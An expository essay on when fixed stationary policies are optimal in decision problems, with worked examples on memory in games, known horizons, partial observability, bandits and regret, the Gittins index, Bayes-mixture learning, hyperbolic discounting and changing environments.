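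A ranking is *selective* if mixing pieces of two sequences never produces a sequence strictly better than both. The ranking of a diner whose only wish is never to give up either beef or lamb permanently is not selective, because eating only one of them forever fails but alternating between them succeeds. Even if the diner is at the same point on the graph every evening, no policy of always taking the same edge can satisfy this wish.

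Discounted reward passes both tests. Adding the same beginning to two sequences adds the same amount to both totals and multiplies the difference between them by a power of γ, which can't reverse their order. If two loops lead the pebble back to the same point, a player who does best to take one of them now does best to take it again on returning. The long-run average payment also passes, as does the objective in *energy games* of keeping a running total from falling too low.

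The theorem covers all finite graphs, so if an objective fails a test, a player needs memory in at least one game but may not need it in many others. Gimbert and Zielonka also found a shortcut, which is to check only games where one player makes all the choices. If neither player needs memory in those games, neither needs it when they play each other.

Bouyer and colleagues generalise the two tests to players with a finite memory, which is a small machine that moves from one setting to another as it reads the labels. The hotel guest needs three settings, for no desserts, one, and more than one. The diner needs two, to keep track of which dish comes next. A given memory is enough for both players in every game if and only if the ranking and its opposite pass weaker versions of the tests. These versions compare sequences only when their beginnings leave the memory in the same setting, and loops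 only when they return the memory to the setting it had when the loop began. The player's action then depends on the position and the memory setting, so the strategy is stationary if the state includes both.

The shortcut of checking only games where one player makes all the choices works only if the same memory is enough for every graph. Bouyer and colleagues give a game in which it fails, even though finite memory is enough for either player when that player makes all the choices. The first player wins if a running total returns to zero infinitely often or grows without limit. The second player can raise the total as far as they like before handing over the pebble, and the first player can then lower it step by step. The first player can win by counting, lowering the total to exactly zero each time before handing the pebble back. With finite memory, however, the first player can count only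 up to some limit, and the second player can always raise the total past it.

### A known last round

Suppose the worker doesn't discount future pay and knows that she will retire after a fixed number of rounds. With three rounds left, moving earns 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 and staying throughout earns 3, so she should move. With two rounds left, both earn 2. With one left, moving earns nothing and staying earns 1, so she should stay. The best action in her home town therefore depends on how many rounds are left, even though her pay there stays the same.

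However, a worker who moves with three rounds left never has to decide with one left. If she starts at home with three rounds left, the stationary policy of always moving is optimal. The example shows only that no stationary policy is optimal for every number of remaining rounds.

With a small change to the example, no stationary policy is optimal even from the start. Suppose that instead of moving for good, she can take a temporary posting that pays nothing in the round when she accepts it and 3 in the next, after which she returns home. With three rounds left, she can earn 4 by accepting the posting at once and staying at home in the last round. If she always accepts, she earns 0 + 3 + 0 = 3, and if she always stays, she also earns 3. A stationary policy that chooses at random does best by accepting about 58 per cent of the time, but it earns only about 3.38 on average.

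The usual solution is to include the number of remaining rounds in the state. Home with three rounds left and home with one left are then different states, and a fixed rule over these states is optimal. This differs from adding the date to the description of a situation just to make any behaviour count as consistent, because the number of remaining rounds changes what each action is worth. The worker therefore has a reason to distinguish the two occasions even if she cares only about her pay.

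It also matters that she knows when she will retire. If she has a 10 per cent chance of retiring after every round, her prospects are the same each time she is at home, and the theorem applies. The lecture notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* give this constancy over time as one reason to study problems with no last round, since a rule that ignores the date is easier to carry out. Even when the retirement date is known, such a rule may be nearly right for a long career. In the original example, a worker who moves whenever she is at home makes a mistake only if she is still there in the final round.

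### Infinitely many states

The proof relies heavily on discounting, which makes the distant future negligible. Without discounting, a problem with infinitely many states may have no optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

A worker on a career ladder with no top rung cares only about her long-run average pay. On rung *i*, she can work for 1 − 1/*i* a round or spend a round climbing to the next rung for nothing. If she always does the same thing on the same rung, she either climbs forever and earns nothing, or stays on some rung and averages less than 1. But if she works for *i* rounds on rung *i* before she climbs, the rounds she spends climbing become a negligible share of the total and her average approaches 1. This requires her to count the rounds she has spent on each rung.

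She could toss a biased coin instead of counting. If she climbs from rung *i* with probability 1/(*i* + 1), she works there for *i* rounds on average, and her long-run average again approaches 1. This policy is stationary, though her actions on a given rung vary. She could also do the same thing every time she is on a given rung and still get as close to 1 as she likes by settling on a high enough rung.

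*Countable state Markovian decision processes under the Doeblin conditions* credits Blackwell with proving that discounted problems have an optimal stationary policy even when the states form an infinite list. It cites Cyrus Derman's work to show that problems with average rewards may not have one. In *On Stationary Policies*, Orkin (1974) reports another of Blackwell's theorems, that if undiscounted rewards are never negative, the states form a list, and an optimal policy exists, then a stationary optimal policy exists.

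*On the Existence of Stationary Optimal Policies* (Peerzada, 2024) summarises Donald Ornstein's results on gamblers who want to reach a goal. If the states can be listed, for any margin, such as 1 per cent, some stationary strategy has at least 99 per cent of the best possible chance of success from every starting state. If there are too many states to list, as when a state can be any real number, this may fail. Ornstein gave an example in which every stationary strategy has less than an even chance of success from at least one starting state.

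### States that look alike

With a finite set of states, a much simpler obstacle is that the agent may not be able to tell them apart. Suppose a restaurant offers beef and lamb every night, but only one of them is fresh. If the diner eats the fresh dish, the other dish will be the fresh one the next night. If the diner eats the stale dish, nothing changes. A fresh dish is worth 1 and a stale one 0. The diner knows all this, but the menu doesn't show which dish is fresh.

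A diner who always orders beef gets at most one fresh dinner, because the lamb is the fresh dish every night after the first. If the diner instead chooses at random each night, ordering beef with probability *p*, the long-run average is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is 1/2, as with a fair coin, which gets the diner the fresh dish half the time, for an average of 1/2. A diner who alternates gets a fresh dish every night except possibly the first, for an average of almost 1.

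This fully justifies ordering beef on Wednesday and lamb on Thursday, even though the menu is the same every night and the diner has no taste for variety and never learns anything new about how the kitchen works. A diner who always made the same choice from that menu would lose nearly everything.

A fixed rule is again enough once the state includes the diner's last order. If the last order was beef, the lamb must be fresh tonight. Either the beef was fresh and the kitchen has replaced it with lamb, or the beef was stale, in which case the lamb was fresh and still is. So "order whatever I didn't order last time" is an optimal stationary policy from the second night on. In more complicated problems, a fixed rule based on the belief state is enough, but the agent must know the dynamics to calculate the belief state and may need a lot of computing power.

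Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, study agents that use a simpler memory in partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), where the agent cannot see the whole state. The agent updates its memory after each round, using only the old memory, its last action and what it now observes. The paper shows that some stationary policy based on the memory is as good as any policy based on the full history if the memory meets two conditions, as the diner's last order does. The agent must be able to predict the reward from each action as well from the memory as from the full history, and it must be able to predict the memory's next setting equally well.

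If the agent's memory lacks relevant information, a policy that changes with the time step can beat every stationary one. In Sinha and Mahajan's example, an agent walks along an endless row of cells and chooses between two actions in each. The right action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the next cell, while the wrong one gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. One action is right in cells 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with the gaps growing by one, and the other is right everywhere else. The agent sees only the colour of its cell, and many cells share a colour. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best rule that always takes the same action for the same colour earns a total discounted reward of about 4. An agent that also knows the time step can follow a fixed list of correct actions and earn 10.

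Chance can help such an agent too. In another of their examples, the agent observes nothing at all, and its best stationary policy takes one of the two actions with probability about 0.39. But Sinha and Mahajan prove that chance is unnecessary if the policy may change from round to round. Some schedule of deterministic rules, one for each round, then does at least as well as any randomized schedule. In the restaurant example, tossing a coin raises the diner's average from almost nothing to 1/2, but ordering beef on odd dates and lamb on even ones raises it to almost 1.

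Sinha and Mahajan explain these effects by comparing an agent that forgets to a team whose members act in different rounds and can't share everything they know. The proof of the Bellman result fails because the agent's memory no longer determines what is likely to happen next. The same memory setting can arise in different circumstances, and how likely each one is depends on the date and the policy.

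### Payoffs that wear out

A diner who does like variety needs a different model, because a dish becomes worth less the more often the diner has had it. *A Taste for Variety* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Karos and Lehrer, 2024) gives each action a basic payoff, and the actual payoff falls in proportion to the share of past rounds in which the agent chose that action. A fatigue parameter between 0 and 1 sets how steeply it falls.

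Suppose beef has a basic payoff of 10 and lamb 1, and fatigue is at its maximum of 1. If the diner has ordered beef on 60 per cent of past nights, beef tonight is worth 40 per cent of 10, or 4. The table gives the long-run average payoff of several policies.

| Policy | Average per dinner |
|---|---|
| The same dish every night | 0 |
| Whichever dish is worth more tonight | 0.91 |
| Strict alternation, or a fair coin every night | 2.75 |
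| Alternating blocks of beef and lamb, each as long as all the dinners before it | Swings between 1.85 and 3.23 |

The diner who always picks the better dish for tonight does badly because he eats beef so often that it becomes worth little more than lamb. If he alternated, he would give up some good dinners now to keep beef valuable.

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that "stationary" strategies are best under some ways of judging long-run performance, but they use the word in an unusual sense. They call a strategy stationary if the share of rounds in which it uses each action approaches a limit. Strict alternation and choosing the better dish each night both qualify, although alternation is history-dependent in the usual sense. The theorem therefore does not support ordering the same dish every night, which earns nothing here. Choosing by a fair coin flip is stationary in both senses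 and does as well as alternation in the long run.

With growing blocks, the shares never settle, so the answer depends on how the diner judges an average that keeps swinging. A cautious diner might judge it by the lowest level to which it keeps returning. By that standard, no strategy beats the best one with settled shares, which earns 2.75 in this example. For a diner who discounts future dinners, *A Taste for Variety* proves that settled shares come as close as one likes to the best possible value if the diner is patient enough and the effect of old dinners fades slowly enough.

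Judged by the highest level to which the diner's average keeps returning, the growing blocks do better, at 3.23. Strategies with settled shares fall short by this standard whenever the best of them uses actions with different basic payoffs. Although the standard counts only the good moments, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also prove that the best average over a fixed number of dinners approaches the best value by this standard as the number of dinners grows.

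A diner who knows the dinners will end on a particular distant date can therefore average at least about 3.23 by eating more lamb early on and saving much of the beef for later. The end date changes this diner's whole plan because every beef dinner makes all later ones worth less, whereas a distant retirement date affects only the last few rounds for the worker deciding whether to move to the city.

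## What does adapting gain when the dynamics are fixed but unknown?

Blackwell's theorem is little help to an agent that does not know the dynamics, because the agent can learn which stationary policy is best only by acting.

Suppose an agent chooses between two options in each of ten rounds. The safe option always gives a reward of 0.5. The unknown option gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent thinks these two possibilities are equally likely.

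An agent can follow a rule that ignores results, such as always taking the safe option, always taking the unknown one, alternating, tossing a coin, or following a preset list of ten choices. Under any such rule, the agent's choice in a given round doesn't depend on whether the unknown option yields a reward. Taking the unknown option therefore yields 0.5 on average, the same as the safe option, and the agent averages 5 over the ten rounds whichever of these rules it follows.

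Now suppose the agent tries the unknown option once and then decides. The trial is worth 0.5 on average. If it pays 1, the agent stays with the unknown option and earns 9 in the other nine rounds. If it pays 0, the agent switches to the safe option and earns 4.5. The expected total is

0.5 + ½ × 9 + ½ × 4.5 = 7.25.

An agent that knew from the start which kind of option it faced would expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5, so the agent that has to find out expects only 0.25 less. That gap stays at 0.25 however many rounds there are, but for an agent that ignores results it grows by 0.25 every round.

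The agent does better on average if it tries the unknown option early, because each round of delay lowers its expected total by 0.25, and a trial in the last round gains nothing. An early trial has an equal chance of gaining 5 or losing 0.5. A very cautious agent might still prefer the safe option, since it guarantees 5 and a failed trial leaves the agent with 4.5.

If the trial fails, the agent takes the unknown option in the first round and the safe one in the second, although neither the options nor its tastes have changed. It is still time consistent, because it planned from the start to switch if the trial failed.

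### Bandits and regret

Problems like this are called *bandit problems*, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. The agent faces several options, called arms, whose payoffs follow fixed but unknown odds. In each round it picks one arm and sees only that arm's payoff.

One trial rarely shows which option is better. Suppose a diner chooses between beef and lamb every night. A good dinner is worth 1 and a bad one 0. One dish is good 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, but the diner knows neither these figures nor which dish is better. The diner's *regret* is the total value they can expect to lose by not always ordering the better dish. Each order of the worse dish adds 0.2 to the regret.

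A diner who ignores results and orders beef at a share *p* of dinners has a regret per dinner of 0.2(1 − *p*) if beef is the better dish and 0.2*p* if lamb is. These add up to 0.2, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more. Total regret grows in proportion to the number of dinners because the diner never uses past meals to choose the next one.

Learning doesn't help much if it stops too soon. Suppose the diner tries each dish once and from then on orders whichever was better, tossing a coin if they tie. This diner settles on the worse dish 40 per cent of the time and so still loses 0.08 per dinner on average. The chance of settling on the worse dish falls exponentially with the number of trials, so the number needed to make that chance negligible over *T* dinners grows only with the logarithm of *T*.

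Rules that spread out their trials can achieve this without knowing *T* or the odds. *Upper confidence bound* rules, for example, add a margin for uncertainty to each dish's average so far and pick the dish with the highest total. The margin shrinks each time the diner orders the dish and grows slowly when they order something else. The diner therefore retries a dish with a poor record, but less and less often.

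In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that no rule can do fundamentally better than this. Their bound covers rules that do well whatever the odds are, meaning that regret always grows more slowly than any power of *T*. This excludes "always order beef", which has no regret if beef happens to be the better dish. For any rule that qualifies, regret after a large number of rounds is at least about

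(Δ / *D*) ln *T*,

added up over all the inferior arms. Δ is the gap between an inferior arm's average payoff and the best arm's. *D* is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much evidence one trial of the inferior arm gives, on average, that it is not as good as the best. For the diner, Δ is 0.2 and *D* is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.081, so regret is at least about 2.47 ln *T*. The bound is exact only in the limit, so the figures in the last row are a guide.

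| Rule | Regret after 1,000 dinners | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores results (in the less favourable case) | At least 100 | At least 100,000 |
| Tries each dish once, then commits | About 80 | About 80,000 |
| Lai and Robbins's lower bound | About 17 | About 34 |

The logarithm comes from the need to avoid giving up on the better dish. A diner who makes that mistake loses 0.2 at every later dinner, so over *T* dinners the chance of making it has to be roughly 1/*T* or less. That requires evidence with odds of about *T* to 1, or ln *T* on a logarithmic scale. Only dinners of the doubtful dish provide such evidence, and each provides *D* on average. The diner therefore has to order the worse dish about ln *T* / *D* times, or about 85 times in the first thousand dinners and 170 in the first million.

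A diner who learns well in this sense never entirely stops ordering the dish that has done worse, even after a million dinners.

### The Gittins index

Regret gives every round the same weight. In the 1970s, the statistician John Gittins found an exact solution for an agent that instead discounts later rewards by a constant factor γ. His solution assumes that the arms are independent and that an arm does not change while the agent plays another.

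An arm's *Gittins index* is the safe payoff per round at which the agent would be indifferent between taking that payoff in every round and playing the arm with the option to switch to the safe payoff later. Gittins's theorem is that always playing the arm with the highest index is optimal. The agent can therefore value each arm separately instead of comparing every possible sequence of trials.

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, work out the index for an arm that pays always 1 or always 0. Let ψ be the probability that it pays 1, and let *F* be the safe payoff. If *F* is greater than ψ, a trial costs *F* − ψ on average in the round when the agent makes it. With probability ψ, the agent then gains 1 − *F* in every later round, and those gains are worth γ/(1 − γ) times as much as a single gain now. The trial is worth its cost if

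*F* < ψ / (1 − γ + γψ),

and the right-hand side is the index. With ψ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, it is about 0.91. The agent should then try the unknown option even if the safe one pays 0.9, although the unknown one averages only 0.5. If γ is 0, only the present round counts and the index falls to 0.5. As γ approaches 1, so does the index.

Suppose there is another unknown option, with a 30 per cent chance of paying 1. Its index is about 0.81. If the safe option pays 0.8, the agent tries the more promising option first, then the 30 per cent option if that fails, and takes the safe one if both fail. If the safe option pays 0.85, the agent never tries the 30 per cent option.

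An arm's index depends only on γ and the agent's current beliefs about that arm, not on how the agent formed them. The date doesn't matter either, because an agent with a constant discount factor weighs future rewards the same way in every round. The Gittins policy is therefore stationary in the belief state, meaning that the agent plays the same arm whenever its beliefs are the same. An observer who sees the same arms on offer in every round, but doesn't know the agent's beliefs, will see it choose differently in what looks like the same situation.

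When the agent knows which round is the last, its policy has to take account of the number of rounds left as well as its beliefs. With ten rounds left, the unknown option from the opening example is worth trying if the safe one yields less than about 0.91, but with one round left it is worth trying only if the safe one yields less than 0.5.

A discounting agent can also stop learning while it is still wrong. If the safe option yields 0.92 and γ is 0.9, the agent never tries the unknown option, and in half of cases it misses a payoff of 1 for ever. Because the agent values the distant future so little, its policy can be optimal without ever approaching the payoff a better-informed agent would get.

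### When learning catches up with knowledge

Actions in a bandit problem bring rewards and information but don't affect what the agent can do next. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* studies a much wider class of problems, in which observations and rewards may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent has a list of possible environments, including the true one, and gives each a positive weight. The *Bayes mixture* is the weighted average of these environments' predictions, and the mixture policy maximises expected reward under it.

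Hutter proved that if a single policy's average reward approaches the best possible in every environment on the list, the mixture policy's does too. In the long run, the mixture policy then does as well on average as a policy that knows the true environment.

The main step of the proof uses a policy's *shortfall* in an environment, which is the gap between the policy's expected reward there and the highest expected reward any policy could get.

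1. The mixture policy maximises the weighted average of rewards across environments, so no other policy has a smaller weighted average of shortfalls.
2. Suppose some other policy's weighted average shortfall is *d*. The mixture policy's is then at most *d*.
3. If the true environment has weight *w*, it contributes *w* times its shortfall to that average, and the other environments can't contribute less than zero. The mixture policy's shortfall in the true environment is therefore at most *d*/*w*.

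If the other policy's shortfall per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, the mixture policy's must do so as well.

In the opening example, each of the two possible environments has a weight of ½. Trying the unknown option once has a shortfall of 0 if the option gives a reward and 0.5 if it doesn't, an average of 0.25. The bound is 0.25 / ½ = 0.5, which equals the agent's shortfall when the option gives no reward.

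Hutter also proves that no policy does at least as well as the mixture policy in every environment on the list and better in at least one. An agent that always takes the safe option does better than the mixture policy if the unknown option is worthless, but much worse if the unknown option is good.

The theorem has a condition because some mistakes are permanent. For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 per round for ever and the other to nothing, without knowing which is which. Whatever its policy, in at least one of the two possible environments it has at least an even chance of choosing the wrong door, after which it can never recover.

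Hutter shows that the condition holds for Markov decision processes in which some policy keeps returning to every state. The proof uses a crude policy in which an agent with a life of *m* rounds acts at random for about *m*<sup>2/3</sup> rounds, estimates the dynamics from what it saw, and then acts as would be best if the estimates were exact. The random phase takes up about *m*<sup>−1/3</sup> of the agent's life. Estimates from *n* observations are typically off by about 1/√*n*, which is also *m*<sup>−1/3</sup> when *n* is *m*<sup>2/3</sup>. The average loss per round is therefore at most *m*<sup>−1/3</sup>, apart from constant factors. An agent with a million rounds would act at random for 10,000 of them, and the random phase and the estimation errors would each cause a loss of around 1 per cent. Total regret may still grow, but more slowly than the number of rounds. The same rate holds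 for the mixture policy if the list of environments is finite.

Each Markov decision process on the list has an optimal stationary policy, but Hutter points out that the mixture policy is in general not stationary. The mixture is not itself a Markov decision process, because earlier observations help predict what comes next by giving evidence about which environment is the true one. The agent therefore needs to remember those observations, which it wouldn't need to do if it knew the dynamics.

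The result also depends on how the agent discounts. It fails under a constant discount factor, for the same reason that the agent with a safe payoff of 0.92 never learns. Hutter's agents must look further ahead as the rounds go on. One suitable scheme gives round *k* a weight of 1/*k*<sup>2</sup>. At round *k*, about half of the remaining weight then falls on the next *k* rounds, so the agent looks roughly *k* rounds ahead.

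The strongest assumption is that the true environment is on the list. Frydman and Goldberg's objection to fixing the possibilities in advance applies here. Even if the true environment is on the list, the bound *d*/*w* is weak when the agent initially gave that environment a tiny weight.

### Exploring in limited time

Hutter's theorem guarantees little for an agent that has only twenty rounds or can get stuck. In *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration*, Loxley (2025) considers agents that have both problems and aim only to learn the dynamics as accurately as they can before time runs out.

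Loxley's simplest example is like two rooms with two buttons in each. In the first room, the left button takes the agent to the second room and the right button does nothing. In the second room, neither button does anything, so the agent can't go back. The agent starts in the first room, doesn't know what the buttons do, and has twenty rounds.

The agent can see the move between rooms only once. That leaves nineteen rounds for the other three combinations of room and button, and the most even split is 6, 6 and 7. An optimal policy therefore presses the right button in the first room six or seven times, then presses the left one, and then alternates between the buttons in the second room.

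The agent does different things in the same room because it has to. If it always pressed the right button in the first room, it would never see the second room, and if it always pressed the left button, it would never learn what the right one does there. If it chose at random with fixed odds, it would often leave much too early or too late.

Choosing the action expected to give the most information in the next round isn't enough either. An agent that did so would try the left button within the first two rounds because it hadn't tried it yet. By then, it would have pressed the right button in the first room at most once. To avoid this, Loxley rules out moves into such dead ends until a certain round and allows them afterwards. In a maze with three traps and a limit of 400 rounds, the resulting policy stayed out of the traps for 383 rounds and spent most of the remaining time in one of them.

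Loxley supports the general claim with six worked examples rather than a proof, and in most of them the policy is optimal or close to it. The method sets the timing by simulating many explorations of the same environment, which an agent with only one chance could not do. The examples therefore show more about how a good explorer behaves than about how an agent new to the environment could work out that behavior.

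In these examples, a policy that depends only on the room cannot do as well as one that adapts. A stationary policy could do as well if the state included a full tally of what the agent had tried and what happened, since the tally also gives the number of rounds that have passed.

### Learning by surviving

An agent can learn something about its environment just by staying alive. In 1998, Peter Sozou asked how an agent should value a delayed reward if the agent might die or the reward might disappear during the wait. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) sets out the derivation.

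Let λ be the *hazard rate*, the risk per unit of time that the agent will die. If λ is constant and known, the chance of surviving until time *t* is *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. A reward at time *t* is worth that fraction of the same reward now, so the agent discounts at the constant rate λ.

Now suppose that λ is constant but unknown. The agent thinks low hazards likelier than high ones and gives λ the probability density (1/*k*)*e*<sup>−λ/*k*</sup>, which has an average of *k*. To find the chance of surviving until *t*, the agent averages over all possible hazards:

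*S*(*t*) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> (1/*k*) *e*<sup>−λ/*k*</sup> *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup> dλ = (1/*k*) / (1/*k* + *t*) = 1/(1 + *kt*).

This is the *hyperbolic* discount function that psychologists have fitted to the choices of people and animals. It falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly, because the longer an agent survives, the lower the hazard it probably faces. An agent facing a high hazard would probably have died early.

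Suppose *k* is 1 a year, and a new agent can have 60 now or 100 in a year. Its chance of surviving the year is 1/2, so the 100 is worth 50, and it takes the 60. If it survives nine years and gets the same offer again, its chance of surviving the tenth is *S*(10)/*S*(9) = 10/11, so the 100 is worth about 91, and it waits. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives the formula for how the expected hazard falls as the agent survives. In this example, it falls from 1 a year to 0.1 over the nine years.

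The agent has changed its response to the same offer, but it has not gone back on a plan. At the start, it would have preferred 100 in year ten to 60 in year nine, because 100 × 1/11 is about 9.1 and 60 × 1/10 is 6. By year nine, it has survived a risk that threatened both payments equally, so both are worth ten times as much as before and their order is the same. The same holds for any two payments on fixed dates, because surviving to age *a* divides both values by *S*(*a*), which can't reverse their order. In terms of Halevy's three properties, the agent's preferences are therefore time consistent, but not stationary or time invariant.

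A different agent might apply the function 1/(1 + *t*) afresh every year, as if it had learned nothing from surviving.

| Choice | Agent that learns from survival | Agent that starts afresh every year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start: 60 now or 100 in a year | Takes 60 (60 against 50) | Takes 60 (60 against 50) |
| At the start: 60 in year nine or 100 in year ten | Prefers to wait (6 against 9.1) | Prefers to wait (6 against 9.1) |
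| In year nine: 60 now or 100 in a year | Waits (60 against 91) | Takes 60 (60 against 50) |

Only the agent that starts afresh abandons its plan. An experimenter who questioned both agents on the first day would get identical answers.

Halevy (2005) generalizes this result in *Diminishing Impatience*, proving that an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule is time consistent exactly when it discounts delay itself at a constant rate, whatever the pattern of the hazard. Sozou's agent meets this condition with a rate of zero, because it discounts only for the risk that comes with delay.

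The best action in a given state may therefore depend on the agent's age. Schultheis and colleagues build this into their method by weighting each future reward by the chance of surviving to receive it, given survival so far. They object that the approximation Fedus and colleagues use has one policy for all ages, so it can't represent an agent that grows more patient.

Sozou's argument shows that impatience of this kind can be rational, but the risk of death probably doesn't explain much of the impatience people show. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than those observed. Human mortality also rises with age. Halevy shows that learning can outweigh ageing, but if the agent starts with Sozou's density, its expected initial hazard must exceed the rate at which the hazard grows. In Tannira and Bettencourt's model of working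 life, age-dependent mortality grows by about 9 per cent a year, so a young adult would have to initially expect a yearly risk of death above 9 per cent.

The argument is more convincing for broken promises. In another of Halevy's examples, some promises of money are worthless and the rest are certain. Someone who compares a payment now with a larger one next week has to worry that the promise of the later payment is worthless. But if both payments are in the future, both carry the same risk, and only the delay between them matters. If the earlier date arrives and the money is there, the person knows that the promise is good and can wait for the larger sum, as planned.

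### When results arrive too late

Unlike these agents, the diner in Gossner and Kuzmics's model can't learn anything while there are still choices to make, because the average result arrives only after the last menu. If the diner can then take an outside option instead, and is not too averse to risk, a strict ranking of the dishes is better than any other rule. This is the strongest result in favour of consistency for agents that start out ignorant, and it depends on how widely the outcomes are spread.

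Every rule has the same expected result, because each dish is equally likely to be the good one, but some rules are riskier than others. In the earlier example with three dishes, a diner with a strict ranking averages 2/3, 1/3 or 0. A diner who tosses a coin for every menu is certain to average 1/3, as is the diner with circular preferences.

Gossner and Kuzmics prove that this result holds beyond the example. Whatever rule a diner follows, the share of dinners that goes to each dish is an average of the shares that strict rankings would produce. Whatever imaginary values we give the dishes, a diner who ranks them by value gets the best one from every menu, so no other rule can achieve a higher total value. Because this is true for all values, no rule can produce shares outside the range that strict rankings and their averages cover. A diner who doesn't follow a strict ranking is in effect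 mixing several, and mixing narrows the range of possible results.

The outside option makes a wide spread valuable. The diner can keep a high average and swap a low one for the outside option, so the diner gains if the good results are better and loses little if the bad ones are worse. For the same reason, an option to buy a share is worth more if the share's price is volatile.

Gossner and Kuzmics also describe two friends on a diet who don't know which foods will help. After a while they compare results, and the less successful one may adopt the other's rule. Suppose they choose from three foods in the same way as the diner, and only one of the foods works. If they follow opposite rankings, the better of their two averages is 1/3 if the food they both rank second works and 2/3 otherwise, which averages 5/9 across the three foods. If both eat a bit of everything, they both average 1/3 and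 have nothing to learn from each other.

The result still holds if payoffs during the trial also count, and if the trial is finite but long enough. The stakes matter more. The same risk-averse person does best with a strict ranking when the stakes are low enough, but by spreading choices evenly when the stakes are very high and the menus favour no dish. In the later model, a consistent rule has a higher expected payoff than other rules only if the diner can abandon it. Kellogg Insight's *Pick a Rule, Any Rule* (2010) is therefore too broad when it summarises an earlier version of the research as showing that people who stand by consistent rules do better in the long run.

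The agent in the ten-round example also benefits from a wide spread of possible rewards. The unknown option is no better than the safe one on average, but it is worth trying because the agent can keep it if it yields 1 and drop it if it yields 0. In both problems, the agent does best by taking a gamble it can later abandon.

The two cases assume different things about when results arrive. Gossner and Kuzmics's diner gets no information until the end, so they have no reason to change the order along the way, and varying it only dilutes the gamble. If the diner instead learned after each dinner what the dish was worth, they would find the good dish within a few nights and then order it whenever it was on the menu, which is two dinners in three. Their average would approach 2/3, compared with the 4/9 that a diner who fixes a ranking in advance can expect even with the outside option.

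## What does adapting gain when the environment keeps changing?

An agent that faces fixed dynamics can almost stop experimenting once it has learned which option is better. If the dynamics change, its evidence goes out of date, and if it still relies on that evidence, it will keep choosing the option that used to be better.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. One gives 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the probabilities occasionally swap without warning. Under *win-stay, lose-shift*, a very simple adaptive policy, the agent repeats its last choice if the reward was 1 and switches otherwise. It has to remember only its last choice and the reward, so the policy is stationary if the state includes both.

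An agent on the better option wins, and so stays, with probability 0.9. An agent on the worse option loses, and so moves to the better one, also with probability 0.9. Whatever the agent did in the last round, it therefore has a 90 per cent chance of now choosing the option that was better then. As long as the odds don't swap, it expects

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

a round. Always taking the better option would earn 0.9. The agent loses 0.08 a round because it reacts to noise: one result in ten on the better option is a piece of bad luck, and the agent treats it as a reason to leave.

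Now suppose the options swap odds halfway through 1,000 rounds. An agent that always takes the option that started out better earns an average of 0.9 a round before the swap and 0.1 after it. For the agent that follows win-stay, lose-shift, expected earnings fall from 0.82 to 0.18 in the first round after the swap, because it will probably choose the option that has just become worse. They return to 0.82 in the next round, so its expected total is about 819, compared with 500 for the fixed choice.

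A fixed choice that is the better option in a share *q* of rounds averages 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.8*q*. When swaps are rare, this is more than the 0.82 from adapting only if *q* is more than 0.9. The agent would also have to know beforehand which option to fix on.

Adapting loses its advantage when the odds swap often, because each swap lowers the adaptive agent's expected payoff by 0.64. If the odds swap every other round, win-stay, lose-shift averages 0.5, the same as a fixed choice. If they swap every round, it averages 0.18, and the agent would do better to shift after a win and stay after a loss.

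A more patient agent could shift only after two losses in a row, restarting the count after each shift. The table compares average rewards per round.

| Rule | No swaps | One swap halfway through 1,000 rounds | A swap every 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the option that starts out better | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Shift after two losses in a row | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

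The patient agent mistakes bad luck for a swap less often but takes longer to notice a real one. It does better than win-stay, lose-shift if the swaps are more than about 16 rounds apart.

### Static, switching and dynamic regret

Whether 819 is a good total depends on the benchmark. When the odds never change, the best single option is also the best in every round, so there is only one natural benchmark. In a changing environment there are several, and *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (Liu, Baudry and colleagues, 2025) defines the regret for each.

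- *Static regret* compares the agent with the best single option, chosen with hindsight and kept throughout.
- *Switching regret* compares it with the best sequence of options that changes no more than a stated number of times.
- *Dynamic regret* compares it with the best option in every round.

In the example with one swap, the best single option earns 500, so win-stay, lose-shift has a static regret of −319, meaning it earns more than any fixed choice would. Taking the better option in every round earns 900, so the dynamic regret is 81. The switching regret is also 81 if the benchmark may change once, because the better option changes only once.

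*Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (Qian and Wei, 2026) gives the best regret rates an agent can guarantee in the worst case. With *A* options and *T* rounds, these are about √(*AT*) for static regret and √(*SAT*) for dynamic regret, where *S* − 1 is the number of times the payoffs change. For two options, 10,000 rounds and 24 changes, the static rate is about 141 and the dynamic rate about 707, ignoring constant factors. The logarithmic regret of an ordinary bandit problem is lower because the odds there are fixed, with a definite gap between the options.

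The factor √*S* arises even for an agent that knows when the payoffs change and starts afresh each time. It faces *S* separate problems of *T*/*S* rounds, with a regret of about √(*AT*/*S*) in each, for a total of *S* × √(*AT*/*S*) = √(*SAT*). Good algorithms do about as well without knowing when the changes come. No algorithm can do fundamentally better, even if it knows how many changes there will be and the payoffs contain no noise.

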